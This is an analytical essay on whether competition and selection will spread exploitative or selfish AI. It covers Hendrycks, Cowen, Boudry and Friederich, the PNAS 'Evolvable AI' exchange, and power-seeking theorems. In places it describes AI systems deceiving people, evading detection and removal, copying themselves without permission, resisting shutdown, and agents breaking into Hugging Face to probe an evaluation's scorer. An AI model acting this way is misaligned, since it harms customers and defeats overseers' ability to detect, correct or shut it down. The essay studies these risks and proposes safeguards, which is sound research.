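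Selection between groups would favour kindness to people only if mixed groups of people and AI systems did better than groups of AI systems alone. Hendrycks doubts that mixed groups would do better for long. Cooperation inside a group can also go with cruelty to outsiders, as in Turchin's warring societies.

Very intelligent systems might instead work out what is right and do it. Hendrycks says this would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people when AI systems apply them, and the systems act on them. Even if each condition independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be only 51%.

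These arguments remove reasons to expect kindness from AI systems, but they don't give a reason to expect harm. That reason has to come from the claim that selfishness is an advantage. Hendrycks also thinks some things that restrain people could restrain AI, including rewards and punishments in training, an artificial conscience that blocks harmful actions, and institutions in which cooperative AI systems band together against dangerous ones.

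### Where selection could act

AI systems face several kinds of selection before and after release. A harmful trait might spread under one kind and disappear under another.

| Level | What passes on | Who or what selects |
|---|---|---|
| Training updates | The model's parameters, from one step to the next | A training algorithm, using a goal set by the developer |
| Release | Parameters, or the data and methods behind them | The developer, largely by test results |
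| Purchase | Features the developer keeps because the product sells | Customers |
| Prompts and agent designs | Instructions and code surrounding the model | Users, companies and automated search programs |
| Open-weight models | Parameters, with later modifications | Anyone who downloads and adapts a model |

In training, an algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly measures a model's errors and adjusts its parameters slightly to reduce them. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats this process as a form of selection that strengthens useful patterns in the parameters and weakens others. Hammond and colleagues compare it to the development of a single organism, although they also call it the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. The organism comparison fits Lewontin's conditions better, because training usually changes one model, without a population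 of rivals leaving different numbers of copies. Training can still make a model harmful, for example by rewarding answers that people wrongly believe to be true.

Release is closer to ordinary selection. A developer compares several candidate models, keeps one and builds the next generation from its parameters or from the methods that produced it. Customers then decide which products earn enough to be worth developing further, and they influence each other's choices. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models people who choose and instruct AI assistants by imitating users who have done well. Users with better results are more likely to be imitated, but this is not guaranteed. The analysis finds where the population tends to settle but does not estimate how long that would take.

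Prompts and agent designs can change while the underlying model stays the same, as in the market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues. Hammond and colleagues note that researchers have built programs that evolve prompts and agent designs. Replacing a prompt removes a harmful trait it contains, but a harmful trait in the model's parameters can affect every product that uses the model. Open-weight models are the hardest to correct, because a developer that discovers a fault cannot recall the copies other people have downloaded.

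The levels can work against each other. Customers may prefer an assistant that flatters them, while the developer rejects flattering models in pre-release tests. But if the developer judges its models by customer ratings, both levels favour flattery.

How the selector measures success also matters. Hammond and colleagues suggest that choosing AI systems by their performance relative to others could favour spite. Suppose an agent can spend £1 to make a rival lose £5. This lowers the agent's profit by £1 but gains it £4 on its rival, so a company would favour it if it kept the agents that finished furthest ahead of their rivals, but not if it kept the most profitable ones. Competition between agents can also produce new abilities. In one experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, AI agents playing hide and seek learned to use tools as each side adapted to the other. Competition over results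 may favour deception as well. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that deception consistently emerged when LLM agents revised their own strategies.

### Why AI might change faster than institutions

Hendrycks points out that the number of generations is what matters in evolution, and that AI generations can be very short. A human child takes nine months to be born and about twenty years to grow up, and inherits only half of each parent's genome, while a computer can copy a model exactly in the time it takes to copy a file. Hendrycks imagines AI systems eventually modifying themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour.

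Successful methods spread between firms faster than human genes spread, but more slowly than AI agents can be copied. General Motors, for example, was slow to adopt Toyota's methods, whereas a company that owns a successful AI agent can install it in every branch at once. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) adds that AI systems do not compete for a limited number of promotions. A company can put the same AI system in charge of a thousand departments, while a ruthless manager can hold only one job at a time.

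AI systems can also pass on what they learn. Biologists call this Lamarckian inheritance, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought animals passed on characteristics they acquired during their lives. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) uses the term for improvements that one AI system learns and later systems inherit, and distinguishes it from Darwinian selection among existing variants. People also pass on what they learn, but teaching takes years and much of the knowledge is lost.

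The worked example earlier shows how much the length of a generation could matter. The number of rounds that exploitative systems need to reach half the population is:

rounds = ln(other systems ÷ exploitative systems at the start) ÷ ln(ratio of their growth factors)

Other systems grow by 5% a round throughout this table.

| Growth of exploitative systems | Share at the start | Rounds to reach half | If a round is a year | If a round is a week | If a round is a day |
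|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 99 | 99 years | 1.9 years | 3 months |
| 6% | 1 in 100 | 485 | 485 years | 9.3 years | 16 months |
| 10% | 1 in a million | 297 | 297 years | 5.7 years | 10 months |
| 6% | 1 in a million | 1,458 | 1,458 years | 28 years | 4 years |

Short generations do not always make selection fast. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* proves a similar result for its model, in which many AI generations pass within each human one. Selection in that model can still take many human generations if the favoured type starts rare or has only a small advantage.

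The table's figures also hold only if the advantage per round stays the same however short the round is, which is often unrealistic. If a misleading sales agent brings in 5% more revenue a year, reviewing it daily will not raise the gain to 5% a day. Faster copying speeds up selection only when the results also arrive sooner. A company can learn within hours which advertisement gets more clicks, but it may take years to find out which pension adviser lost its clients' savings. Rapid selection therefore tends to favour whatever looks good quickly, including exploitation that brings in money now and causes losses later.

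Selection needs variation, so exact copies of an AI system cannot evolve until errors, deliberate changes or learning make them differ. Speed can also help people correct faults. A developer that finds a fault in a model running on its own computers can fix every copy overnight, but no firm can change its staff's habits that quickly. AI's speed is most dangerous when harmful traits spread before anyone notices them, or in copies that nobody can update.

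### Cowen's objection

In the 2023 Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks's case was a string of verbal arguments. He wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models, and asked why Hendrycks had not built one before reaching such an extreme conclusion. He wanted a model to include two features.

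One of Cowen's arguments was that people copy and recommend AI systems that please them, at least in the early years. Users had already moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 because they preferred it. Some people might choose ruthless systems, but Cowen doubted that everyone would, since he does not look for ruthless employees himself. He thought the main question was how ruthless people would want the systems working for them to be, which would depend on the job.

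The other was that people can use contracts to control AI systems. In what economists call a principal-agent problem, an owner (the principal) cannot see how hard an agent works, so the owner ties the agent's reward to results. Suppose extra effort costs the agent £20 and raises expected revenue by £50. On a flat wage, the agent has no reason to make the effort. If it instead pays the owner a fixed fee and keeps the revenue, it gains £30 from the extra effort, so it does what the owner wants. This works well if the agent is indifferent to risk. An agent that dislikes risk needs a steadier income, which weakens its incentive to work. Cowen expects that such an agent would work less, but often still do a fair amount. If AI systems did no work at all, people might stop investing in them.

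Both features make it harder for an AI system to exploit its own user, but they protect everyone else much less. A sales agent that cheats pensioners may please its owner, and a contract that rewards it for revenue will encourage it to cheat more. Contracts also work only if the owner can measure the result and the agent responds to the reward, and it is unclear what payment would mean to an AI system.

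Hendrycks draws on some formal theory, namely the Price equation and Godfrey-Smith's conditions for natural selection. These can be used to work out how a trait will change once its effect on copying is known, but not to find that effect. Of the argument's five premises, the ones about variation and inheritance are the easiest to state formally and to check against data. Hendrycks uses examples and analogies to support the others: that exploitation increases copying, that people fail to correct it in time, and that the result is worse than existing institutions. In his lecture slides, he says the strength of selection depends on how much competition and variation there is. He judges that both are likely to be high but doesn't measure either. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich question how far natural selection can explain AI development.

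Even a very simple model shows which numbers are missing. In the worked example, exploitative systems grow by 10% a round and others by 5%. Suppose people find and remove a fraction d of the exploitative systems each round. Those systems then become more common only if:

1.10 × (1 − d) > 1.05

This gives a threshold of about 4.5%. If people remove more than that share of exploitative systems each round, the systems become rarer. If they remove less, the systems still take over, but more slowly. With growth of 6% instead of 10%, removing 1% a round would be enough. Hendrycks does not estimate the advantage or the rate of removal, and neither does Cowen in his post.

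## Does human control over copying prevent this?

Hendrycks expects competition to spread selfish AI systems, but people still decide which systems to release, copy and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich base their objection on that control. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions for selection. Dog breeding also meets them, though, and has produced spaniels as well as fighting dogs. They conclude that we can't tell from these conditions alone whether AI will become selfish.

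### How Darwinian is AI development?

Boudry and Friederich take their framework from Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), which treats natural selection as a matter of degree. The book places populations in a "Darwinian space", where each dimension measures one way they can resemble the clearest biological cases.

One dimension is the accuracy of copying, which should be high but not perfect, since perfect copies never differ. Another is how far success depends on an individual's own traits and not on luck, which alone determined success among Borel's coin tossers. A third is how smooth the "fitness landscape" is. On a smooth landscape, a small change in a trait makes a small difference to success, so a population can improve step by step, whereas on a rugged one a small change can be useless or fatal. Finally, some organisms leave reproduction to special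 cells, such as eggs and sperm, while slime moulds have no such clear division. Weaker cases of natural selection include empires, which grow without clearly reproducing, and most computer viruses, which copy themselves but do not vary.

AI development also differs from the clearest cases of natural selection in how traits are passed on. Most animals inherit only from their parents, and their genes change a little at a time. Developers borrow from many earlier systems, including their competitors', and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. A useful feature can then remain in use after the system it came from is gone, so it matters less which system leaves descendants. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection explains less of the result when traits are passed on this way.

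Human control over copying is a better argument against selfish lineages of AI than against exploitative features. A misleading way of quoting prices can spread from one company's sales agent to a rival's even if neither agent has any descendants. Bacteria borrow genes in a similar way, and *The evolution of AI* (Open Forum) describes this as one way they become resistant to antibiotics without waiting for the right mutation.

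Boudry and Friederich care most about whether anyone directs the process. Engineers partly understand their systems, so they can predict what many changes will do. They also choose which versions to keep, and this matters more because people who knew what they wanted would determine the cumulative result even if every change were random.

### Breeding for obedience

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this test, even house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. AI systems meet the test more easily. GPT-5 exists because its developer decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 copied itself and competed with other models in the wild.

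Owners often kill dogs that attack people, or at least prevent them from breeding, so aggression lowers a dog's fitness. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to treat deceitful or domineering AI in much the same way. They accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions by using Lewontin's broad definition to show that AI is under natural selection, then drawing conclusions that are plausible only for selection that nobody directs.

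*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* takes Boudry and Friederich's argument further, claiming that we need not worry about AI wanting to enslave or exterminate people. Boudry and Friederich themselves are more careful. An army might breed AI for killing, as people have bred dogs for fighting, and that AI would be domesticated in their sense but not safe.

An intelligent system might undermine human control over copying by working out which traits its breeders want and pretending to have them. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. A Darwinian explanation would also need each generation to become slightly more selfish without provoking an effective response from developers.

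The reply answers the concern about deliberate pretence, but selection can also favour misleading behaviour in systems that have no intentions, as it did with the sales agent that made customers misjudge the price.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that competition doesn't have to make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete for passengers, yet flying has become much safer. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed security failures that led to costly settlements and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite predictions that competing operators would neglect safety.

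They acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate than a reactor, because it has many more uses and engineers know less about how it works. But dog and crop breeders managed for centuries without knowing about DNA. Breeding by trial and error sometimes went wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous.

The airline comparison is most convincing for AI that harms its own users. Passengers care about crashes because they are on the plane. People who live under the flight path have much less influence over the airline. The public is in the same position when a company's AI system profits at the public's expense. Their protection comes from regulation and liability, which also contributed to both industries' safety records.

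The objection depends on people keeping control of copying. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the result could be gravely dangerous if AI systems "go feral", meaning that they start copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money. Even then, they suggest, a very intelligent system might plan its own successors instead of leaving them to blind selection. Natural selection would then no longer shape those successors, but people would have no assurance about what the system would plan.

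### Evolvable AI

On 20 April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a more worried account, *Evolvable AI*, in *PNAS*. Evolvable AI means systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. The abstract, as reprinted by The Living Library, contrasts "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what counts as success and control copying, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which success means spreading in an open environment. Boudry and Friederich draw almost the same distinction between human-controlled and uncontrolled selection when they contrast domestication with going feral.

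Breeding of this kind is already common in AI research. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes several of the paper's examples. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt improve prompts by repeatedly varying and selecting them. AutoML-Zero evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations, and these programs rediscovered central ideas in machine learning.

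The paper's main objection to the comparison with farm animals concerns correlated traits, which change together even when people select for only one. Breeding cows to give more milk does not help them escape, but selecting AI for intelligence might help it escape. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says in its summary, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, that thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control, while selection for intelligence will make AI better at deceiving people and escaping.

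Selecting systems for capability also raises their average ability to evade control if the two are positively correlated, even if the developer doesn't select for that ability. Suppose a developer tests many systems and keeps the top tenth by capability score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chosen systems will average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If the ability to evade control has a correlation of 0.5 with the score, they will also average about 0.88 standard deviations above the mean in that ability. With a correlation of zero, selecting for the score wouldn't change that average.

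An organism can do harm without being intelligent. The rabies virus changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. Cyanobacteria had no goals, but the oxygen they released through photosynthesis made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life. The paper predicts that any efficient self-copying AI would sooner or later divert resources that people need, because it would draw on the same supplies.

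Neither the virus nor the cyanobacteria had a selfish motive, so the debate over whether breeding would remove selfishness from AI addresses only part of the danger. Breeders could produce an obedient system that helps one group of people harm another, and an uncontrolled system could ruin its surroundings as cyanobacteria did.

*Evolvable AI* also discusses whether AI might be starting a "major transition", Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith's term for the rare reorganisations that made more complex life possible. The paper does not conclude that it is, because people still maintain the computers that AI runs on and deployment policies still limit open-ended evolution. It also describes catastrophe as less likely while humans still control selection.

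### The exchange in *PNAS*

Boudry answered in a letter to *PNAS*. In *What Does AI Want?*, he calls the letter a condensed version of an earlier essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which quotes the April paper's objections at length. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) replied in *Reply to Boudry* on 2 July.

The April paper objects that Boudry and Friederich assume central control of copying. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, so thousands of users, hobbyists and competitors influence which versions spread. The paper argues that this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry replies that farming was never centralised. Many medieval farmers shaped crops without a common plan, and dog breeders developed many different breeds. He argues that having different people choose which versions to copy makes AI less likely to converge on one type, such as a selfish one.

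AI agents chosen by different people may still converge on the traits that all the selectors favor. Dog owners disagree about ears and coats, but few will keep a dog that bites them. Companies may want AI agents for very different jobs and still choose nearly all of them by revenue, in which case an agent that earns more by misleading people could do well across those jobs.

A larger number of selectors also makes it more likely that at least one is careless. If each of 500 independent developers has a 1% chance of releasing a system that copies itself, the chance that at least one does is about 99%. The July reply does not discuss the number of selectors again.

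**Selection after release.** A developer may select an obedient model, but platforms may then favour versions that hold people's attention or get past filters, and criminals may favour versions that are good at attacking computers. The April paper argues that this later selection can bring selfish traits back. Boudry accepts that this could cause harm, but he attributes the harm to the people doing the selecting. He compares them to tobacco companies, which designed cigarettes to be addictive for profit.

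The tobacco example supports the April paper on the narrower question of whether competition can spread exploitative AI, because cigarettes harmed people on a vast scale under full human control. Boudry's distinction matters more for choosing a remedy. Ordinary law can deal with a company that profits from an addictive product, but a fine would have no effect on software that copies itself and has no owner.

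Müller and colleagues argue that even human-controlled selection can go wrong because tests of complex AI will be "phenotypic", meaning that testers will observe what a system does without fully understanding the mechanism behind it. Such tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

Suppose a system fails catastrophically once in 10,000 uses. A test with 1,000 trials would miss the failure about 90% of the time. If people then used the system a million times a day, it would fail about 100 times a day. Testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 10,000. If the system behaved differently during tests, even 30,000 trials would not be enough.

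The two sides also disagree about whether AI already deceives people. The April paper claims that it does and that this makes unsafe systems harder to identify. Boudry thinks much of the apparent deception is storytelling, since a model trained on human writing will continue a story about a rogue AI in character. He adds that developers retrain models that behave badly, so deception lowers a model's fitness. Müller and colleagues answer that deception gives AI power over people whether it came from evolution or training.

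Why a model deceives matters less here than which deception retraining removes. A customer loses the same amount of money even if the model is only playing a part. If developers retrain only the models they catch, the remaining deception will tend to be the kind they don't notice.

Boudry points out that people have selected chess programs for ability for decades without making them harder to control. This is good evidence that greater ability doesn't automatically bring a desire to dominate. It is weaker evidence that people could control a system that did have a harmful aim, because skill at chess is of little use outside chess. An AI agent's ability to write software, earn money and persuade people would also help it escape. Müller and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between usefulness and controllability.

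### Antibiotics and the growth example

The April paper compares imperfect control of evolving AI to antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Attempts to remove the AI would similarly favour the variants best at avoiding removal, unless the attempts were completely effective. Boudry agrees that this would make feral AI very hard to eradicate.

In the earlier growth example, removing 5% of the exploitative systems each round is just enough to make them rarer, because it cuts their growth from 10% to below the other systems' 5%:

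1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045

The exploitative systems now grow by 4.5% per round, slightly more slowly than the others. Starting from 1% of the population, their share falls to about 0.6% after 100 rounds. This result favours Boudry and Friederich, because people can reduce that share even if they miss 95% of the exploitative systems each round. The margin is small, however, so the share takes about 145 rounds to halve.

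Now suppose one of the ten exploitative systems can escape detection and passes this ability to its copies. The number of systems with this ability still grows by 10% a round.

| Round | Other systems | Exploitative, detectable | Exploitative, undetectable | Exploitative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 9 | 1 | 1% |
| 50 | about 11,400 | 81 | 117 | 1.7% |
| 100 | about 130,000 | about 730 | about 13,800 | 10% |
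| 150 | about 1.5 million | about 6,600 | about 1.6 million | 52% |
| 200 | about 17 million | about 60,000 | about 190 million | 92% |

This result favours Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. Exploitative systems reach half the population after about 150 rounds here, compared with about 100 without any removal, so removal delays the takeover but does not prevent it. Inspectors would also get a false impression of progress, because by round 100 the systems they can detect fall from 0.9% to 0.5% of the population, while exploitative systems as a whole rise to 10%.

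Removing more of the detectable systems would hardly change the last three rows, because nearly all the exploitative systems are undetectable by then. It could even help the undetectable ones if the two types compete for victims, as antibiotics help resistant bacteria by killing the bacteria that compete with them for food.

The second result assumes that hiding doesn't slow a system's growth. If the undetectable system instead avoided suspicion by exploiting people in only one round out of ten, its average growth would be about 5.5%. It would then take about 1,450 rounds to reach half the population and would do much less damage per round. If hiding lowered its growth below 5%, it would become rarer even if inspectors removed none. Inspectors can also improve, and if they learn to remove more than about 4.5% of the hidden systems each round, those systems will become rarer too.

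Boudry expects a long contest of this kind, with neither side winning permanently. His main precedent is the decades-long contest between computer viruses and security software, which has not led to a true catastrophe. But he and Friederich point out in their paper that most computer viruses do not vary when they copy themselves. People write the new versions, so the precedent mainly shows how human attackers fare against human defenders.

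He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. A parasite that needs its host suffers when the host dies out, but AI systems might not need people in the same way. Boudry mentions an exception, the large animals that early humans hunted to extinction. He thinks feral AI would be in a weaker position than those hunters because it would face well-behaved AI systems working for people.

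### How near is the danger?

The April paper argues that some research is moving closer to uncontrolled selection. One of its examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that keeps an archive of coding agents, uses a language model to produce modified versions, and tests them. The agents improve their own ability to write code, including the code of later agents. Boudry replies that people set the tests, which are fixing software bugs and solving coding problems. An agent that did something else well would leave no descendants, so he counts this as breeding.

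He also objects to the paper's warning of a "Wuhan moment" for AI, because the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had long evolved in wild animals, whereas AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues say that he misunderstood the comparison. They meant that scientists already knew the routes a new disease could take to reach people, and that stricter rules could have limited those routes before the pandemic.

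They also point to reports of AI systems that copied themselves without explicit instructions or permission. They acknowledge that evolution did not cause this behaviour, but think it opens the way to uncontrolled selection. But selection also requires variation that copies inherit. Even with such variation, an escaped system might stay harmless for some time. A reader of Boudry's essay commented that feral dogs still wag their tails because they descend from dogs that people bred to be friendly. However, inherited friendliness would protect people only until selection removed it, which could happen quickly if generations were short.

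Müller and colleagues rely on the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They do not claim to know how much time is left. But because some experts think evolving AI could destroy human society, they argue that policy should address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

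That goes further than the Rio wording, which covers only cost-effective measures. A ban on AI that copies itself without permission might cost little, since few businesses need such AI. A ban on publishing open-weight models would cost much more and need stronger evidence. The reply also cites the shared "intuition" of Hendrycks and its own authors as grounds for alarm. Their intuition deserves some weight, but they all reason from the same evolutionary theory, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

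### Can people reward good conduct?

Breeding involves rewarding good systems as well as removing bad ones. People can give good systems more customers or computing power, provided they can tell which systems deserve it. In the model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, selection favours no alignment with human interests if people target their rewards below a minimum accuracy.

A simpler calculation, separate from that model, shows why such a minimum can exist. Suppose an AI system loses 4 units of growth by treating customers well, and customers give a reward worth 10 units to any system they believe treated them well. If they judge correctly 60% of the time, a good system receives 6 units on average and a bad one receives 4. The difference of 2 is less than the 4 units lost, so selection favours the bad system. If they judge correctly 80% of the time, the difference is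 6 and selection favours the good system. The minimum is 70%, where the difference equals the growth lost.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines what happens when the environment rewards good conduct only some of the time. Its model follows a population of copies of one agent, called a lineage. In each generation, every copy chooses between completing its task and following a rule of conduct. For example, a sales agent might have to choose between closing a sale and telling the customer about a cancellation fee.

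In the example, the environment rewards doing the task in 80% of generations and good conduct in the other 20%. It rewards the same choice for every copy in a generation. Copies that make that choice leave a fixed number of successors, and the rest leave none.

A single copy has the best chance of a reward if it always chooses the task. But if every copy does this, the whole lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. The lineage's chance of surviving ten generations is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

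A lineage does better by dividing its copies. Let f be the share that choose the task, and suppose each rewarded copy leaves two successors. The population multiplies by 2f when the environment rewards the task and by 2(1 − f) when it rewards conduct. Its long-run growth rate is:

0.8 × ln(2f) + 0.2 × ln(2(1 − f))

This is highest when 0.8/f = 0.2/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.8.

| Share of copies choosing the task | Chance that a copy is rewarded | Typical growth factor per generation |
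|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.21 |
| 95% | 77% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 0.79 |
| 100% | 80% | 0 in the long run |

Selection therefore favours lineages that match how often the environment rewards each choice. If people never reward breaking a certain rule, the best lineage never breaks it. This supports Boudry and Friederich's view that the outcome depends on what people select for. Rewarding good conduct only some of the time has limited effect, however. In the 80/20 case, four-fifths of the copies make the other choice whenever people want good conduct.

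The result depends on strong assumptions, which Brennan and colleagues acknowledge: all copies face the same conditions, the wrong choice leaves no successors, and the shares are exact. If each copy instead dealt with a different customer and faced separate odds, a task-only lineage in a large population would multiply by about 1.6 a generation and the 80/20 lineage by only 1.36. If conditions were shared but the wrong choice left one successor instead of none, the factors would be about 1.74 and 1.66. Agents that ignore the rules therefore die out when breaking them can end the whole lineage, as when a regulator withdraws a model everywhere, but may do very well if the penalty is an occasional lost customer.

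Testing can also favour the wrong agents. If a developer rewards only completed tasks, an agent that pursues only the task will outperform all others in testing and fail only after release, when conduct starts to count. Giving the agent fixed weights for task and conduct does not fully solve this, because a valuable enough task will eventually outweigh the rules of conduct.

Brennan and colleagues prefer an agent that learns from experience how often people reward each choice, which they call socialization. Later training can undo it. Suppose an agent starts with one imaginary reward for each choice and then sees people reward good conduct 100 times in a certain situation. It will choose the task over good conduct about 1% of the time in that situation. After ten rounds of training that rewards only the task, this rises to about 10% (11 out of 112), and after 100 rounds it reaches 50%. Ten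 times as much experience of good conduct would take ten times as long to reverse. But violations become common well before the agent's usual behaviour changes, and an agent that forgets old experience changes sooner.

A built-in prohibition avoids this problem and suits cases where a single violation would be disastrous, though a mistaken prohibition cannot correct itself. In the paper's experiments with small neural networks, both the training target and memory affected the outcome, but the paper does not claim that deployed language models work the same way.

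### Remedies that act on copying

Some of Hendrycks's remedies, such as an artificial conscience, try to give AI systems better traits to pass on. He also wants to reduce competition, so that developers feel less pressure to copy whatever performs best. Better traits help only while copies keep them, and anyone who modifies an open-weight model can try to remove them. Reducing competition would weaken selection for every trait that wins customers at other people's expense, but rivals would have to keep an agreement that each of them gains by breaking, like Alexander's fish farmers.

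The April paper's main remedy is central human control over replication, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says must be "absolute and complete". According to The Brighter Side of News, the paper also proposes human approval before AI systems deploy or host themselves, records of where modified models came from, and routine tests that make deception a disadvantage.

Complete control would solve the antibiotic problem, since no system could escape and multiply. But it is impossible for open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and by the paper's reasoning, anything less favours variants that evade control. The growth example suggests that imperfect control is still worth having, because 50 extra rounds would give inspectors time to learn to detect the hidden systems. Boudry disagrees with the paper about how close the danger is, but he too supports measures against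 self-copying AI and thinks such agents should probably be illegal.

Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators cannot enforce the distinction between breeding and ecosystems until they can measure it. They propose checking an AI system, including the software around the model, for five properties. The sales agent from the opening example has most of them.

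| Property | The sales agent |
|---|---|
| It can create copies or new instances of itself | No, the company installs them |
| Prompts, memories, code or other features persist in later versions | Yes, through its prompt |
| Something produces variation | Yes, the company tries new wordings |
| Something selects among versions | Yes, the company compares revenue |
| It can act on its surroundings | Yes, it deals with customers |

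Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact systems to record the lineage of prompts, memories, tools and model changes, so that investigators could trace a harmful trait to its source. They would also forbid systems from acquiring cloud computing on their own or deploying themselves without supervision. Developers would have to be able to revoke each variant, and before release they would have to test that the system shuts down when told to, even in unfamiliar conditions.

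These rules are more practical than absolute control, and they could catch a system before it went feral. They would do less about the sales agent, which could follow all of them and still mislead customers. The company already controls all the copying and could revoke the agent at any time, but it has no reason to do so while the agent brings in the most revenue, unless refunds, fines or lost customers cost it more than the misleading wording earns.

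## Must an AI's goals follow what survives competition?

The misleading sales agent from the opening example stays in use because its wording earns money, which can happen even if the agent has no goal of earning money, or any goal at all. Much of the fear about advanced AI concerns systems that do have goals, at least in the sense that they pursue an outcome across many situations and try another method when one fails.

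An AI system pursues a final goal as an end in itself and an instrumental goal, such as money, computing power or continued operation, as a means to another goal. The same conduct can have different causes. A system might hide a fee because profit is its final goal, because it needs money for something else, or because somebody instructed it to in its prompt. A company that uses revenue to choose which systems to copy will copy all three kinds.

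### Seeking resources with no history of competition

An AI system could come to seek resources even without selection among AI systems. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any capable system with a goal would tend to protect itself and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Suppose a system's only final goal is to prove a mathematical conjecture. More computers would help, as would money to buy them. The system also can't finish the proof if someone switches it off or gives it a different goal. In *Instrumental succession* (2026), Estep lists the means that Omohundro and Bostrom thought would serve most final goals: self-preservation, keeping the goal unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

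This gives one answer to Boudry and Friederich, who asked where an AI system's selfishness would come from if people had not bred it to be selfish. A lasting goal, some understanding of its situation and an ability to plan would be enough to produce selfishness, even if the system had no selfish ancestors and no fondness for power.

Turner and colleagues turned part of the idea into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They model the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing the actions that collect the most reward over time. They define an agent's power in a state as how much reward it could collect from there, averaged over many reward functions.

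In a small example, an agent can let people switch it off, or it can stay on and settle permanently in one of three other states. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four final states. A patient agent heads for the state worth 4. Being switched off is worth 4 in only 6 of the 24 arrangements, so in the other 18 the agent does best by staying on. With 99 other states instead of three, staying on would be best in 99% of arrangements.

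The general result has the same form. Suppose one action leads to a copy of every option that another leads to, plus some more. Then, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the action with more options as favour the other.

The theorems assume that the agent acts optimally, which real training doesn't guarantee, and they give equal weight to every rearrangement. The 75% in the example is a share of possible reward functions. It would be the probability that a real system resists being switched off only if developers picked rewards at random. If developers succeed in making "switched off when asked" the best outcome, they have chosen one of the other 6 arrangements, and the number of arrangements they didn't choose is irrelevant.

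Philosophers have raised further objections. In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), David Thorstad raises five challenges to treating the leading theorems of this kind as grounds for expecting AI to disempower humanity. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow examined the informal argument by asking what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He found that it would tend to leave less to chance, keep its own desires unchanged and prefer choices that leave more choices open later. He did not find a tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the argument gives at best weak support for expecting catastrophe.

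An AI system can keep its options open, for example by staying switched on, without exploiting anyone. The earlier condition for profitable exploitation still applies, so the mathematical system would have good reason to buy its computers rather than steal them if stealing would get it switched off. These arguments help explain why a capable AI system might seek resources, but not how it would get them.

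### Do today's models have goals of this kind?

Boudry thinks the word "goal" misleads people because it covers two different things. Animals have drives that persist across situations and serve to keep them alive. The goals people program into a machine are narrow, apply only in a certain context and involve no concern for the machine itself; a chatbot, for example, does nothing until someone prompts it.

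Boudry contrasts deception by a language model with deception by a moth. The moth doesn't know that its wing pattern fools birds, but the genes for the pattern become more common when birds fall for it. He says a language model gets no such benefit after release, because nothing about its future copies depends on how well it deceives anyone.

That claim is too strong, because in the opening example the number of copies of the sales agent did depend on how profitably it misled customers. The agent is in the same position as the moth. Boudry is right that this falls far short of a drive to survive. He accepts that natural selection in the wild could eventually produce such drives, but only after millions of rounds.

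One of his readers objected that AI agents already pursue goals for about an hour at a time, and that this period was doubling roughly every seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) reported faster recent growth, with a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. But METR measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that AI systems can complete, and a system can finish a long task without keeping any goal afterward.

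An agent with short-lived goals can still use harmful means to reach them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber-security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, and METR later reported that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. They didn't need to want survival or wealth to do this. Training that rewards high scores may have encouraged the behavior, so the case doesn't clearly separate the effects of planning from those of selection. But it shows that giving a sufficiently capable agent a narrow task does little to protect outsiders.

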